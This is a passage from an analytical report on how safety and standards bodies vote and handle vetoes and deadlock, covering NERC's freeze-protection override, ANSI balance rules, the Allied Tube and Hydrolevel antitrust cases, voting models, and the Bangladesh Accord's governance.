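| Require advance approval of long extensions | Owners must ask the enforcement authority for more time |
| Review constraints more often | Owners must review each one at least every 36 months |

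The rule is also stricter for new plants. From October 2027, an owner can no longer open a plant by promising to finish its freeze protection later, and must either finish it first or claim a constraint.

The new definition no longer mentions cost, but the list of constraints still allows for it. An owner can claim a constraint if freeze protection would force a plant to retire early without an acceptable replacement, or would lead the owner to cancel a plant under development. Wind turbine towers manufactured before October 2029 are also exempt if they enter service before October 2031.

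The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, asked FERC to remove the two exemptions based on retirement and cancellation. It argued that inspectors would need to examine a large amount of financial and other information to decide whether freeze protection would make a plant uneconomic, and that their decisions would be subjective. The ISO/RTO Council, which represents regional grid operators, was similarly concerned that owners and inspectors might both lack the information to judge such a claim, and it wanted owners to document claims objectively. Both organisations generally supported the rule.

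These criticisms are one reason not to treat every "no" vote as an attempt to avoid costs. Regional grid operators have their own segment in NERC's ballots, and their council wanted to make it harder for plant owners to avoid the requirements. Some voters may have rejected the earlier drafts for similar reasons.

Nobody asked FERC in written comments to weaken the rule, not even the companies with the most to lose, which had no vote at this stage. Calpine and the Electric Power Supply Association, which both have a stake in power plants, joined the proceeding but filed no comments on the rule. They may have been satisfied with the exemptions, or they may have expected FERC to reject any complaint.

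NERC urged FERC not to order the changes the scientists' group wanted. In September 2025 FERC approved the requirements as NERC had written them, but made them effective on October 1 because NERC's timetable would have delayed them until January 2026, in the middle of winter. It also ordered NERC to report every two years, for a limited period, on how owners were using the constraints. Those reports should help show whether the exemptions are narrow or widely used.

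The override therefore produced a rule stricter than the one in force but weaker than some of its supporters wanted. NERC could remove the voters' power to block the rule, but plants might still close rather than pay to comply.

### How often rules fail

Proposals seem to be rarely defeated in the end. In a ballot on NERC's own procedures, 194 of the 223 pool members responded and approval reached 92.88 percent, according to NERC's *Ballot Results* (2010). More recent rules on planning and ride-through also passed by wide margins. The board went a long time without using Section 321, which suggests that deadlock on an urgent federal order was unusual before 2024.

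Final results make the process look smoother than it is, though. The drafting team normally holds a final ballot only after an earlier round has reached two-thirds approval and the team has stopped making substantial changes. Each member's earlier vote carries over to the final ballot unless the member changes it. Since the 2023 reforms, the team can skip the final ballot if approval has already reached 85 percent and it has dealt with the comments. A better measure of failure would count every ballot, the projects the Standards Committee ended, and the requirements drafters dropped to win votes.

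A federal deadline doesn't always lead to deadlock either. On July 16, 2026, FERC ordered NERC to file rules by the end of the year for data centres and other large computing facilities (POWER Magazine, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). These facilities can change their demand for electricity almost instantly, which can destabilise the grid. The rules had passed their final ballot by mid-October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). They would cover facilities that use at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100 kilovolts or more, but they still need approval from NERC's board and FERC (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*).

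Data-centre companies fit most naturally among the large electricity users, a segment that has long been short of voters. Utilities and power companies, which fill most of the other segments, are voting largely on their own obligations when the subject is cold-weather equipment, but in this ballot they were voting partly on data-centre companies' obligations. That may have made the rules easier to pass, but it creates the opposite risk, that voters will worry too little about costs they don't pay. Data-centre companies have a simple remedy, since ten of them voting would be enough to give their segment full weight.

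### A smaller ballot body

The two failures in 2024 helped persuade NERC that it needed a different system. Henry's *Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Task Force* links the review the board ordered in February 2025 to the trouble with those two projects and to older difficulties in keeping up with new technology.

In July 2025 the task force proposed replacing the open ballot body with 22 representatives, two from each of 11 sectors. A company and its affiliates would have to choose one sector, which would stop large utilities from voting in several. Representatives would consult their sector before voting and publish written reasons afterwards. The task force kept the two-thirds threshold and the 75 percent quorum but hadn't decided how to weight the votes. If each representative had one vote, eight could defeat a proposal by voting "no", and six could block it by not responding,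 because the ballot would fall short of the quorum.

Voting through representatives can also change the result even if no one's opinion changes. Under the existing formula, a segment that is 60 percent in favour contributes 60 percent of its weight to the "yes" side. Two representatives who follow their sector's majority would both vote "yes", and the minority would not be counted. If each segment in NERC's hypothetical ballot had voted this way, approval would have risen from 68.6 to 87.5 percent, because only the generators had a majority against. Conversely, a rule with 45 percent support in every sector would get no votes. The task force asked how representatives should vote when their sector has no clear consensus.

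Curry's *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?* reports that the final recommendations, which the board accepted in February 2026, include a ballot body of around 24 members and fewer segments. The ballot is meant to confirm a consensus that drafters have already built, rather than reveal late in the process that there isn't one. Curry reports that some utilities worry about losing a range of views and about pressure on experts to review proposals faster. In *NERC Standard Modernization Effort Moves to Implementation Phase*, Mitchell expected NERC to begin phasing in the changes in May.

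APPA and TAPS (2025), two trade associations that represent transmission-dependent utilities, firmly opposed a draft recommendation to combine those utilities and the load-serving entities in one voting segment. In NERC's hypothetical ballot, "no" votes from all 70 participating transmission-dependent utilities would have lowered approval by about 9 percentage points if the utilities had a segment of their own. In a merged segment with 95 other voters, the same votes would have lowered it by about 4. A small utility that depends on a larger company's lines has reason to care about that difference, particularly if the larger company votes in the same segment.

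The task force also discussed a separate process for rules that a regulator or NERC's board has ordered. The representatives would hold a single advisory ballot, and the board would see the result and their written reasons before deciding. If this procedure had existed in 2024, the board could have adopted both power-plant rules after one vote, without invoking any special power.

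## One member, one vote: balance rules and packed meetings in standards bodies

NERC limits each industry group's influence when it counts the votes. Many committees that write product and building standards instead give every member one vote and limit how many seats a group can fill. This works only if the committee puts each member in the right group and keeps control of the decision. A balanced committee achieves little if a larger meeting can reverse its vote or one officer can act in its name.

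### The one-third limit

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organisations that write technical standards in the United States and approves the results as American National Standards. ANSI (2025) requires each organisation to put a standard to a vote by a "consensus body", which must be open to anyone with a direct and material interest in the subject. The organisation can't reserve votes for its own members or create undue financial barriers to taking part.

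ANSI's traditional test of balance limits each interest category to a third of the seats when a standard deals with safety, and to half when it doesn't. Every organisation must consider at least three categories: producers, users, and a general-interest category for people whose business fits nowhere else. It can add others, such as labour, insurers, regulators or testing laboratories. AARST (2026), which writes radon standards, follows the same test and aims to limit each category to a third of any committee responsible for a standard.

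ANSI describes the limit as the historical criterion, and its Executive Standards Council can approve a different one. If a committee is unbalanced and has no such approval, the organisation must reach out to the missing groups, but this outreach may not succeed. Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021), in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations*, found that "balance" has no generally accepted definition and that standards bodies apply it in very different ways.

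ANSI also prohibits dominance, which it defines to include leadership and leverage as well as numbers. But nobody has to test for it unless an affected party alleges it in writing. The groups most likely to be harmed, such as a consumer group with one part-time volunteer, may be the least able to gather evidence of it.

Under the usual voting threshold, a group at the one-third limit can block a proposal unless every other member votes for it. ANSI's example of an acceptable voting rule requires a majority of members to return ballots, counting abstentions, and two thirds of those voting "yes" or "no" to approve. Suppose a committee has 24 members, eight of them producers, and is considering a safety change that every producer opposes. If the other 16 all support the change, it gets exactly two thirds and passes. If one of the 16 abstains, the change gets 15 votes out of 23, or 65 percent,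 and fails.

Low turnout can let the same eight producers pass a standard they like. Thirteen of the 24 members must return a ballot. If the producers vote "yes", four others vote "no" and one abstains, the standard passes with eight of 12 votes, although only a third of the committee voted for it. The other 11 members would have had a chance to vote, since ANSI requires a committee that votes at a meeting to let absent members vote before or afterwards.

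Opponents who lose the vote still have some rights. When a member votes "no" and gives reasons related to the proposal, the organisation must try to resolve the objection and tell the member in writing what it decided and why. If the objection remains, the organisation must tell the member how to appeal. It must also send the objection to the whole committee, whose members can then change their votes. This gives a lone safety expert a way to reach colleagues who hadn't noticed a problem.

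It gives a lone producer the same opportunity, and a way to delay a standard it can't block. A substantive change made to satisfy an objector has to go out for public comment, and an appeal adds more time. ANSI requires every organisation to hear appeals about procedure, but not about technical content, and it normally won't hear an appeal itself until the organisation has finished.

### Who counts as a producer

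A committee can meet the one-third limit and still have a producer majority, depending on how it defines its categories. ANSI's list of possible categories includes both "manufacturer" and "distributor and retailer", so a 24-member committee with eight manufacturers, eight distributors and eight users meets the limit. If the manufacturers and distributors all dislike a costly safety feature, they have 16 votes, enough to pass a standard without it even if every user objects. ANSI prohibits creating categories to avoid the balance requirement, but that purpose would be hard to prove because manufacturers and distributors are different businesses.

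Consultants are harder to classify. ANSI goes by the business interests of their employer or of the sponsor they represent, and it defines a sponsor as an organisation that provides funds specifically to support someone's work on the standard. An engineer who earns most of her income from manufacturers but attends the committee at her own expense therefore has no sponsor. She has no reason to think of herself as anyone's representative and may be scrupulously fair, but she may also be reluctant to annoy her clients.

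ANSI requires members to disclose funding from the standards organisation or other entities, so that the organisation can decide whether it changes their interest category. This is only a partial answer, because disclosures are hard to check. ACCT (2025), which writes standards for ropes courses and zip lines, asks applicants to name their own interest category and list affiliations that might affect it. AARST seats people as individuals and reveals their affiliations and sponsors on request, so an outsider has to suspect a problem before asking.

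Misclassifying a single member can change a result. Suppose one of the 16 non-producers on the 24-member committee is a consultant who shares the producers' view. The safety change then gets 15 votes out of 24, or 62.5 percent, and fails. The official membership list would still show that producers make up exactly one third of the committee.

Stricter classification would have a drawback too. In a narrow field, nearly everyone who knows the product has worked for a company that makes it. If a committee counted them all as producers, it would have to turn many away to keep producers under a third, and fill the remaining seats with people who know less. ANSI asks for users with technical knowledge "whenever possible", but allows others to take part.

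### Votes by country

International standards bodies give votes to countries instead of interest groups. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), each country takes part through its national standards body. Countries that commit to active work on a committee are its participating members, or P-members, but other countries may also vote on a full draft. *DIS rules*, a guide to a ballot held in 2009 and 2010, quotes the two conditions for approving a draft at the time: at least two thirds of the votes cast by P-members had to be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast could be negative.

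Here are three possible results for a committee with 30 voting P-members and no abstentions:

| P-members' votes | Other countries' votes | P-members in favour | All votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 yes, 9 no | None | 70% | 30% | Fails because over a quarter are against |
| 21 yes, 9 no | 10 yes | 70% | 22.5% | Passes |
| 19 yes, 11 no | 20 yes | 63.3% | 22% | Fails because P-members fall short of two thirds |

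When only P-members vote, the two-thirds condition is redundant, because any draft with no more than a quarter of votes against has at least three quarters in favour. Among 30 countries, the quarter limit reduces the smallest blocking minority from 11 to eight. The two-thirds condition matters only when other countries also vote, and it stops them from carrying a draft that too many P-members reject. ISO's routine committee decisions need only a simple majority of the P-members voting unless a rule specifies otherwise, according to its procedures as Metanorma reproduces them.

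Giving each country one vote keeps any one country from dominating, but an industry still can. Each country's position comes from a national committee, and a multinational company can have employees on several of these committees, much as a large utility can vote in several of NERC's segments. If eight of 30 delegations relied mainly on the same industry's experts, that industry could block a draft even though it has no vote of its own.

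The same question applies to CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the European committee writing standards to support the EU's AI Act, because it also works through national standards bodies. The number of countries that vote for a draft would not show how many of the experts behind those votes work for AI developers.

### Packing a fire-code meeting

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes the National Electrical Code, which many American states and cities adopt into law. Around 1980 the code allowed builders to run wiring through steel tubing, called conduit. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed allowing plastic conduit too, and one of NFPA's expert panels approved the proposal. The proposal then needed a simple majority of the members attending the association's 1980 annual meeting.

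The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) describes how Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies and sales agents to fill the meeting with new members recruited only to vote against plastic conduit. At oral argument, counsel told the Court that Allied had collected 155 members, including executives, employees, sales agents and a sales director's wife. Together the steel companies had 230 votes. The proposal lost by 394 to 390.

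LexPlug's summary of *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* reports that Allied spent over $100,000 on its recruits' memberships, travel and expenses, and that group leaders directed the recruits at the meeting with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The spending came to about $650 per recruit, a modest amount for keeping a competitor out of a national code.

If Allied's 155 recruits had stayed home and everyone else had voted the same way, the proposal would have won with 62 percent of the vote. Without any of the steel companies' 230 votes, it would have won with 70 percent. The absence of just five recruits would have changed the result.

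The packing worked because few ordinary members came. NFPA had more than 31,500 members, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.*, so roughly one in 40 voted. If a tenth of the membership had voted by post, 155 recruits would have made up about 5 percent of the vote. But most postal voters wouldn't have heard the debate, and many would have known nothing about conduit.

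A different threshold could also have protected the panel's decision. The proposal needed approval from a majority of the meeting. If NFPA had instead required a two-thirds vote to reverse the panel, the opponents would have needed 780 votes against the 390 supporters, 386 more than they had. That rule would make packing expensive, but it would also make it harder for members to correct a panel that had made a mistake or that producers had captured.

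Indian Head appealed to NFPA's board of directors. When the board refused to overturn the vote, Indian Head sued under federal antitrust law. According to Judge Lumbard of the appeals court, the jury found Allied liable and awarded $3.8 million in damages before trebling. The trial judge set the verdict aside under the *Noerr* doctrine, which protects people from antitrust liability when they lobby the government, even to hurt a competitor. Allied had argued that influencing NFPA was a way of influencing legislation, since governments routinely adopt the electrical code.

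The appeals court restored the verdict, and in June 1988 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed by seven votes to two. The Court held that NFPA did not count as a legislature merely because legislatures adopted its code. Its members included companies with an economic incentive to restrain competition, and Allied had taken part in the decision rather than petitioning someone else to make it. The holding covered harm that the code caused through its effect on the market, apart from any law that adopted it.

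The Court rejected Allied's defence that it had followed NFPA's rules. It reasoned that private standards can benefit competition only if safeguards prevent members with an economic interest from biasing the process. An association can't make anticompetitive conduct lawful by adopting rules without such safeguards. A standards body therefore can't rely on "one member, one vote" as proof that its procedure is fair.

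The decision didn't settle whether plastic conduit was safe. The steel companies were defending the stricter code, but a company could use the same method of controlling an open vote to defeat a safety requirement. The legal remedy might differ, though. Indian Head could sue because it had lost sales. People who would have been safer under a rejected requirement usually don't compete with the companies that rejected it, and antitrust law offers them much less.

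### Small meetings after Allied Tube

NFPA's floor votes can still involve few people. *What happens in Vegas stays in Vegas…(well, not this time)*, an article in the trade magazine Cabling Installation & Maintenance, put the association's membership at more than 75,000 and the quorum at 100. According to NFPA (2026), a motion on the code for fuel stations and repair garages passed by 128 to 73 at the 2026 technical meeting, so the majority would have gone the other way if 28 people had changed sides.

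The members' floor vote is a recommendation to a smaller body, the Standards Council, which decides whether to issue the standard. Anyone dissatisfied with a motion's result can appeal to the council, and in 2026 they had 20 days to do so. The council can give weight to factors the vote count doesn't reflect, such as the expert committee's view and how the votes were gathered.

The council may have to weigh a committee's unanimous support for a proposal against a narrow vote by members to reject it. In May 2002 members voted 81 to 80 against requiring organisations such as Underwriters Laboratories to provide independent certification of commercial fire alarm systems (Security Sales & Integration, *Certified Fire Alarm Systems Proposal Defeated by*, 2002). The committee responsible for that part of the alarm code had supported the proposal unanimously (Security Systems News, *Certification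 fails one vote*).

Some of the 81 may well have voted against the proposal to avoid the cost of certification, but part of the alarm industry wanted the stricter rule. The owner of an alarm company told Security Sales & Integration that certification would have raised the standard of fire alarm systems, and the CSAA, a trade association for companies that monitor alarms, appealed against the defeat. Art Black, a fire protection consultant, attributed some of the opposition to people misreading the proposal. He told Security Systems News that many thought it would impose all the requirements of a more demanding type of monitoring.

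At a meeting in November 1993, members voted to send a proposed standard for a new kind of lightning protection back to its committee. According to EC&M's *Council nixes NFPA 781*, supporters asked the Standards Council to issue the standard anyway. They accused their opponents of distorting the record, pointed to the money that conventional, more expensive systems earned, and implicitly threatened a lawsuit over restraint of trade. The council concluded that sincere concerns about the technology had motivated the vote, and it let the result stand.

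The opponents probably had money at stake, but they may also have been right. A financial interest is a reason to examine an argument closely, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. If the council had overturned every vote in which the winners stood to gain, it would have had to issue standards for unproven safety equipment whenever the makers of older equipment objected.

Safety advocates fill meetings too. When the International Code Council, which writes model building codes, met in Baltimore to vote on a requirement for sprinklers in new homes, firefighters and burn survivors came by van, bus, train and plane. The requirement stayed, as Firehouse's *After ICC Vote, Fire Sprinkler Mandate Stands* reported. Most people would regard this as better than what Allied did, because the firefighters weren't trying to keep out a competitor and had seen what house fires do. But those differences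 don't count under a rule that gives each person present one vote, and both groups won by bringing more people.

Attendance also costs money, which favours companies over most other participants. Metanorma's version of ISO's procedures counts travel and the value of experts' time, at both national and international level, as part of the total cost of writing a standard, and it encourages remote participation. ANSI's rule against undue financial barriers doesn't fund travel. A manufacturer can treat these costs as a business expense and may recover them many times over from a favourable standard, while a hospital, union or charity has to take the money from a budget meant for something else.

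### An officer who needed no majority

A company can sometimes get what it wants from a standards body without a vote. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler safety code that 46 states had adopted by 1982. The code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, because a boiler that heats without enough water can explode. Companies could write to ASME to ask what the code meant, and one manufacturer took advantage of this.

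McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these cutoffs for decades. In early 1971 it lost an important customer to Hydrolevel, a smaller rival whose device included a time delay. John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.*, Justice Blackmun (1982) described how James and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and planned a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay satisfied the code. James and Hardin helped draft the letter, wording it to get a negative answer.

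Another McDonnell & Miller vice president signed the letter. ASME's staff passed it to Hardin, as they normally would with a question about his part of the code. A chairman could answer without consulting the subcommittee if he treated the reply as an "unofficial communication". Hardin therefore wrote the answer to a question he had helped to write. A full-time ASME employee signed it without checking its accuracy and sent it out on the society's stationery.

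The reply warned that a device with a time delay might let the water fall to a dangerous level before it stopped the fuel. The appeals court later pointed out that a device placed high enough could start its delay early and still cut off the fuel in time. But soon after the reply, McDonnell & Miller's sales staff were telling customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

When Hydrolevel found out and demanded a correction, the subcommittee did vote. James had become its chairman by May 1972, and it confirmed the part of the original reply that required the fuel to stop immediately at the minimum water level. In its answer to Hydrolevel that June, the main committee acknowledged that the code didn't prohibit time delays, but included a warning about them that James had suggested. Customers remained reluctant to buy the device.

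One person could issue the 1971 letter, so neither limiting producers' seats nor raising the voting threshold would have stopped it. Requiring a second member to approve each interpretation might have stopped it, unless that member was James. A rule keeping officers out of questions that affect their employers' competitors would have excluded James. Hardin could still have answered unless ASME also barred officers from ruling on inquiries they had helped to draft.

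After the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about Hydrolevel's difficulties in 1974, an ASME committee investigated and decided that all the society's officials had acted properly. The committee never learned that James had been involved in the original inquiry. His role became public in March 1975, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued within a few months, but before the trial it sold, for salvage value, everything it owned except the lawsuit.

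In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled six to three against ASME, holding that a standards body is liable under antitrust law for what its officers do with apparent authority, even if they act only for themselves or their employers. ASME had argued that it should be liable only if it had approved its officers' conduct or they had acted in its interests. Justice Blackmun answered that making liability depend on approval would encourage ASME to supervise its officers as little as possible, since it could avoid liability by not knowing what they did.

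## Vetoes, deadlock and who decides when a vote fails

Hardin could answer on ASME's behalf because nobody else had to agree with him. Many safety committees have the opposite problem, because a member can veto decisions. How much a veto matters depends on what happens after a member refuses. An operator has little reason to bargain if refusing keeps the old rules in place, but it may prefer to agree if it expects a regulator or an arbitrator to take over.

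### Four kinds of veto

Unanimity gives every member a veto. Consensus usually does too, though a member who dislikes a decision may let it pass by staying silent. A committee can instead require a majority within each group, which protects the groups from one another without letting a lone dissenter block a decision. Some rules give vetoes to named members, such as the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. A high threshold can also create an unwritten veto. If a committee of nine needs seven votes to act, three operators can block a decision by voting together.

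This table compares the four on that committee as it considers a necessary safety change. In the third column, every member, including the operators, has a 0.7 chance of supporting the change. In the last column, one operator is certain to oppose it.

| Rule | Who can block | Chance of adoption | Chance if one operator always opposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Any member | 4% | 0% |
| Majority within each group | Two operators or three independent members | 58% | 36% |
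| Simple majority, with a veto for one named operator | That operator, or any five members | 66% | 0% if the opponent holds the veto, otherwise 61% |
| Seven votes of nine | Any three members | 46% | 26% |

A single company that opposes a change has the most power to block it under unanimity or when it holds the named veto. Under a majority within each group, it needs a second operator to join it. If all three operators oppose the change, it fails under every rule in the table.

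### The most reluctant member sets the limit

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defined a veto player as any person or group that must agree before the status quo can change. He argued that change becomes harder as veto players disagree more, and that adding another veto player can never make change easier. He was writing about governments, but his reasoning also applies to a safety committee.

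Suppose the strictness of a rule runs from 0 to 100, the current rule is at 20, and each side prefers whichever rule is closer to its ideal. The operators' ideal is 30, so they would accept anything between 20 and 40. The independent members' ideal is 80, so they would accept anything stricter than 20. Both sides therefore prefer any rule between 20 and 40 to the current one, and Tsebelis called this range the winset. If the independent members can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, they can get a rule just below 40, whereas the operators can get 30 if they make the offer.

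Adding an insurer with a veto and an ideal of 60 changes nothing, because the insurer would accept any rule the other two could agree on. A small company with a veto and an ideal of 22 would lower the limit from 40 to 24, and one with an ideal of 15 would block any tightening. The position of the most reluctant veto player therefore matters more than the number of vetoes on a committee.

The model leaves out side deals. An operator might accept a rule at 50 in return for a longer deadline or help with the cost. Operators also have a reason to exaggerate their reluctance, since the others can't observe their real limit.

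### How unanimity can cause more mistakes

Unanimity would protect well against needless rules if each of nine members had a 0.3 chance of supporting one and voted independently, because all nine would then support it only 0.002 percent of the time. But Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that strategic voters won't behave this way.

When a jury must be unanimous to convict, a juror's vote to acquit changes the result only if all the other jurors vote to convict. A juror who leans towards innocence may therefore reason that, if her vote matters, everyone else has seen signs of guilt. She may then vote to convict despite her own doubts. If many jurors reason like this, a unanimous conviction is weaker evidence of guilt than it appears.

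The same calculation works for a committee of nine that needs unanimity to adopt a safety change. Suppose half of all proposals are necessary, each member's private evidence is right 70 percent of the time, and members consider the two kinds of error equally bad. They vote without discussing their evidence. Members whose evidence favours the change vote "yes", and those whose evidence is against it vote "yes" with probability s. At equilibrium, a member with evidence against the change must be indifferent between her two votes, assuming the other eight vote "yes":

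0.3 × (0.7 + 0.3s)⁸ = 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.7s)⁸

The left side represents a necessary change and the right side a needless one. The solution is s = 0.77, so members vote against their own evidence about three quarters of the time when it is unfavourable. The results are:

| Rule and behaviour | Necessary changes adopted | Needless changes adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Five votes of nine, members follow their evidence | 90% | 10% |
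| Unanimity, members follow their evidence | 4% | 0.002% |
| Unanimity, members vote strategically | 52% | 20% |

When members vote strategically, a committee that requires unanimity is more likely to reject necessary changes and to adopt needless ones than a committee that decides by simple majority. Under unanimity, even a very large committee would adopt only about 53 percent of necessary changes, and it would adopt about 23 percent of needless ones. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that under any threshold short of unanimity, both kinds of error disappear as the group becomes very large.

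Real committees discuss their evidence before voting, and a member who shares her doubts doesn't need to guess what the others know. The model also assumes that everyone wants the right answer. An operator that opposes every costly change will vote "no" whatever it infers from the other votes, so no costly change will pass under unanimity. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's argument therefore applies more to the independent members, who may suppress a sound objection because they think everyone else must know better.

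### What a refusal costs

Suppose a safety change would cost an operator 10. If nothing follows a refusal, blocking the change costs nothing, so the operator blocks it. If a refusal brings an 80 percent chance that a regulator will impose a rule costing 15, the expected cost of blocking is:

0.8 × 15 = 12

The operator accepts the change because 12 exceeds 10. It would accept anything costing less than 12, so the rest of the committee could ask for a little more. The operator has the same veto in both cases, and only the default outcome differs.

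The operator has to believe the threat. If an imposed rule would cost it 15 and accepting would cost 10, it accepts only if it thinks the chance of imposition is above two thirds. At 60 percent, blocking has an expected cost of 9, so the operator refuses. NERC's board had never used its override before 2024, so voters may not have expected it to act.

Delay also weakens the threat. If the operator discounts costs by 10 percent for each year of delay, an expected cost of 12 falls to 10.8 after one year and 9.7 after two. The operator will therefore no longer agree if the regulator takes two years to act, even if everyone is sure that the regulator intends to act.

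A strict default also gives the other side a reason to refuse. In the strictness scale example, suppose a deadlock leads to an imposed rule at 70. The operators would accept anything up to 70, but the independent members, whose ideal is 80, would accept nothing weaker than 70 because they could get that by waiting. Waiting is good for safety if the imposed rule is well designed. If the regulator knows less than the committee, both sides may end up with a rule that costs more and prevents less harm than one they could have written together.

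### When one member can go ahead

Employers in Ontario have joint health and safety committees that can recommend improvements such as better hearing protection or more training. If a committee tries in good faith to reach consensus and fails, either co-chair can send the employer written recommendations, according to the Government of Ontario's *Part II*. The employer must reply in writing within 21 days.

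The managers on the committee can't block a worker's proposal from reaching the employer by refusing to agree to it. They otherwise lose little power, because the proposal is only a recommendation. A written exchange may embarrass an employer if someone later gets hurt, so it probably discourages careless refusals, but an employer that objects to the cost can still reject the proposal.

American aviation uses a stronger fallback. Under *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), a guidance circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), pilots, mechanics and other employees report safety problems voluntarily. A committee made up of a company manager, an employee representative and an FAA inspector reviews each report. If the committee accepts a report, the FAA generally takes no enforcement action over the violation it describes. Reports involving matters such as crime, drugs or deliberate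 falsification are treated differently.

The committee works by consensus. Under the FAA's definition, each member must find a decision acceptable but doesn't have to think it is the best one. The organisations they represent are supposed to let them use their own judgement. If members can't agree about a report involving an apparent violation or a medical or qualification issue, the FAA's member decides whether to accept it.

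On these reports, the company and the union can argue against the FAA's decision but can't block it. The FAA still has a reason to listen to them, because it says it couldn't obtain much of this safety information any other way. If its inspectors often rejected reports over the other members' objections, employees might stop submitting reports.

The fallback doesn't cover expensive repairs. When the committee recommends a fix for a systemic problem, the company may implement, modify or decline it. If it declines, the programme's manager, who may also be the company's representative on the committee, records the reason in a database. The FAA keeps its ordinary legal powers over violations, but a company can lawfully refuse a worthwhile fix that no regulation requires.

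### The Bangladesh Accord

Rana Plaza, a building in Dhaka that housed garment factories, collapsed on April 24, 2013, killing more than 1,100 people and injuring more than 3,000. Within weeks, global unions and clothing brands signed a five-year agreement, the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013). The brands promised to make their suppliers accept inspections and carry out repairs by fixed deadlines, and to stop buying from suppliers that persistently refused. They also had to negotiate prices that made the repairs affordable. Each brand paid towards the programme in proportion to its production in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year.

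The Bangladesh Accord adopted governance rules in June 2013 that put a committee of three brand representatives and three union representatives in charge of the programme. The committee's chair, from the International Labour Organization (ILO), had no vote. The factory owners, whose buildings the programme inspected, had seats only on an advisory board. The brands, however, funded the programme and were also assessed, since the committee judged whether they had kept their promises.

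The committee tried to reach consensus. If it couldn't, it decided by majority, which required four of the six votes, so either side could block a proposal by voting together. Ties were less harmful because inspections didn't need the committee's approval. The committee appointed a safety inspector who was independent of the companies, factories and unions, and it couldn't interfere with inspections or the publication of reports without clear evidence of incompetence or malfeasance.

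Disputes about whether a signatory had broken the agreement went to the committee, which had 21 days to decide. Either party could then take the dispute to binding arbitration, and courts in the losing party's home country could enforce the result. A brand could therefore still lose in arbitration even if its three allies on the committee supported it.

The unions tested this in 2016, when they charged two brands with failing to make suppliers finish repairs on time and failing to make the repairs affordable. The committee deadlocked on both charges. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017), all three union representatives found merit in one of the charges and all three brand representatives found none. When the unions went to arbitration, the brands argued that the Accord allowed appeals only against a decision, and that a tied committee hadn't made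 one.

The tribunal rejected this argument, which would have let three brand representatives protect any brand from arbitration just by voting together. It noted that the Accord didn't specify what a decision had to contain, and that a 21-day limit left little time for an elaborate written ruling. The committee had investigated the charges and recorded its conclusion in writing. The tribunal held that the claims could proceed, as the court announced in *Arbitrations under the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*.

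The arbitration also reached a deadlock. Each side chose one arbitrator, but they couldn't agree on the third, and the Accord didn't name anyone to choose for them. *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (Levine and Ambast, 2020) describes how the parties eventually asked the secretary-general of the Permanent Court of Arbitration to complete the tribunal. This required the brands to cooperate, which a more determined opponent might have refused to do.

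Both cases ended in settlements, and the tribunal closed them in July 2018, two years after the unions filed the first. It never ruled on whether the brands had broken the agreement. The prospect of a binding award probably encouraged the brands to settle, as the default-outcome calculation predicts, but they may have had other reasons, such as avoiding bad publicity.

### Giving factory owners a veto

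By then, some factory owners had gone to court after losing their customers, and the government was threatening to shut the programme down, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025), a memo that the group wrote with two other labour-rights organisations. The brands and unions now risked losing the inspections altogether if they refused to share control with the owners. They agreed in May 2019 to hand their operations in Bangladesh to a new body, signed a detailed agreement in January 2020, and completed the handover that June.

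The new body gave industry, brands and unions equal representation, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2020) reported. Under the articles of association of the RMG Sustainability Council (2023), or RSC, each group has six of the 18 directors. All the industry's directors come from the two associations of garment exporters. The voting rules changed as much as the membership did:

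| | Accord, 2013 | RSC, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Three brand, three union | Six brand, six union, six factory owner |
| Rule | Majority if consensus fails | Consensus |
| If the body deadlocks | Binding arbitration of disputes under the agreement | Mediation |
| Quorum | Two members from each side | Two directors from each group |
| Inspections | Independent safety inspector | Chief safety officer with similar protection |

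The RSC board has neutral conveners, who can help the directors agree but can't decide for them. The RSC's *Governance* names the ILO's country director in Bangladesh as a convener. A group could also prevent a decision by sending fewer than two directors to a meeting. The company's general meeting decides by majority, but only on business the board has already endorsed and only when all three founding members are represented, so the brands and unions can't use it to outvote the owners.

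The brands still have a separate binding agreement with the unions, now called the International Accord. Its steering committee still has equal numbers of brand and union members and a neutral ILO chair, according to the International Accord's *Governance*. But the committee can't order the RSC to act. Clean Clothes Campaign complains that the brands can meet their obligations in Bangladesh only through the RSC, which doesn't answer to the Accord's staff.

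Under the RSC's consensus rule, a group with one seat has the same formal veto as a group with six. The fall in the unions' share of the seats, from half to a third, therefore matters less than it seems, although Clean Clothes Campaign blames it for much of the RSC's trouble. The important changes were that the owners gained a veto and that a deadlock no longer led to a binding decision. Restoring the unions to half the seats would achieve little if the board kept the consensus rule.

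### What happened under the new rules

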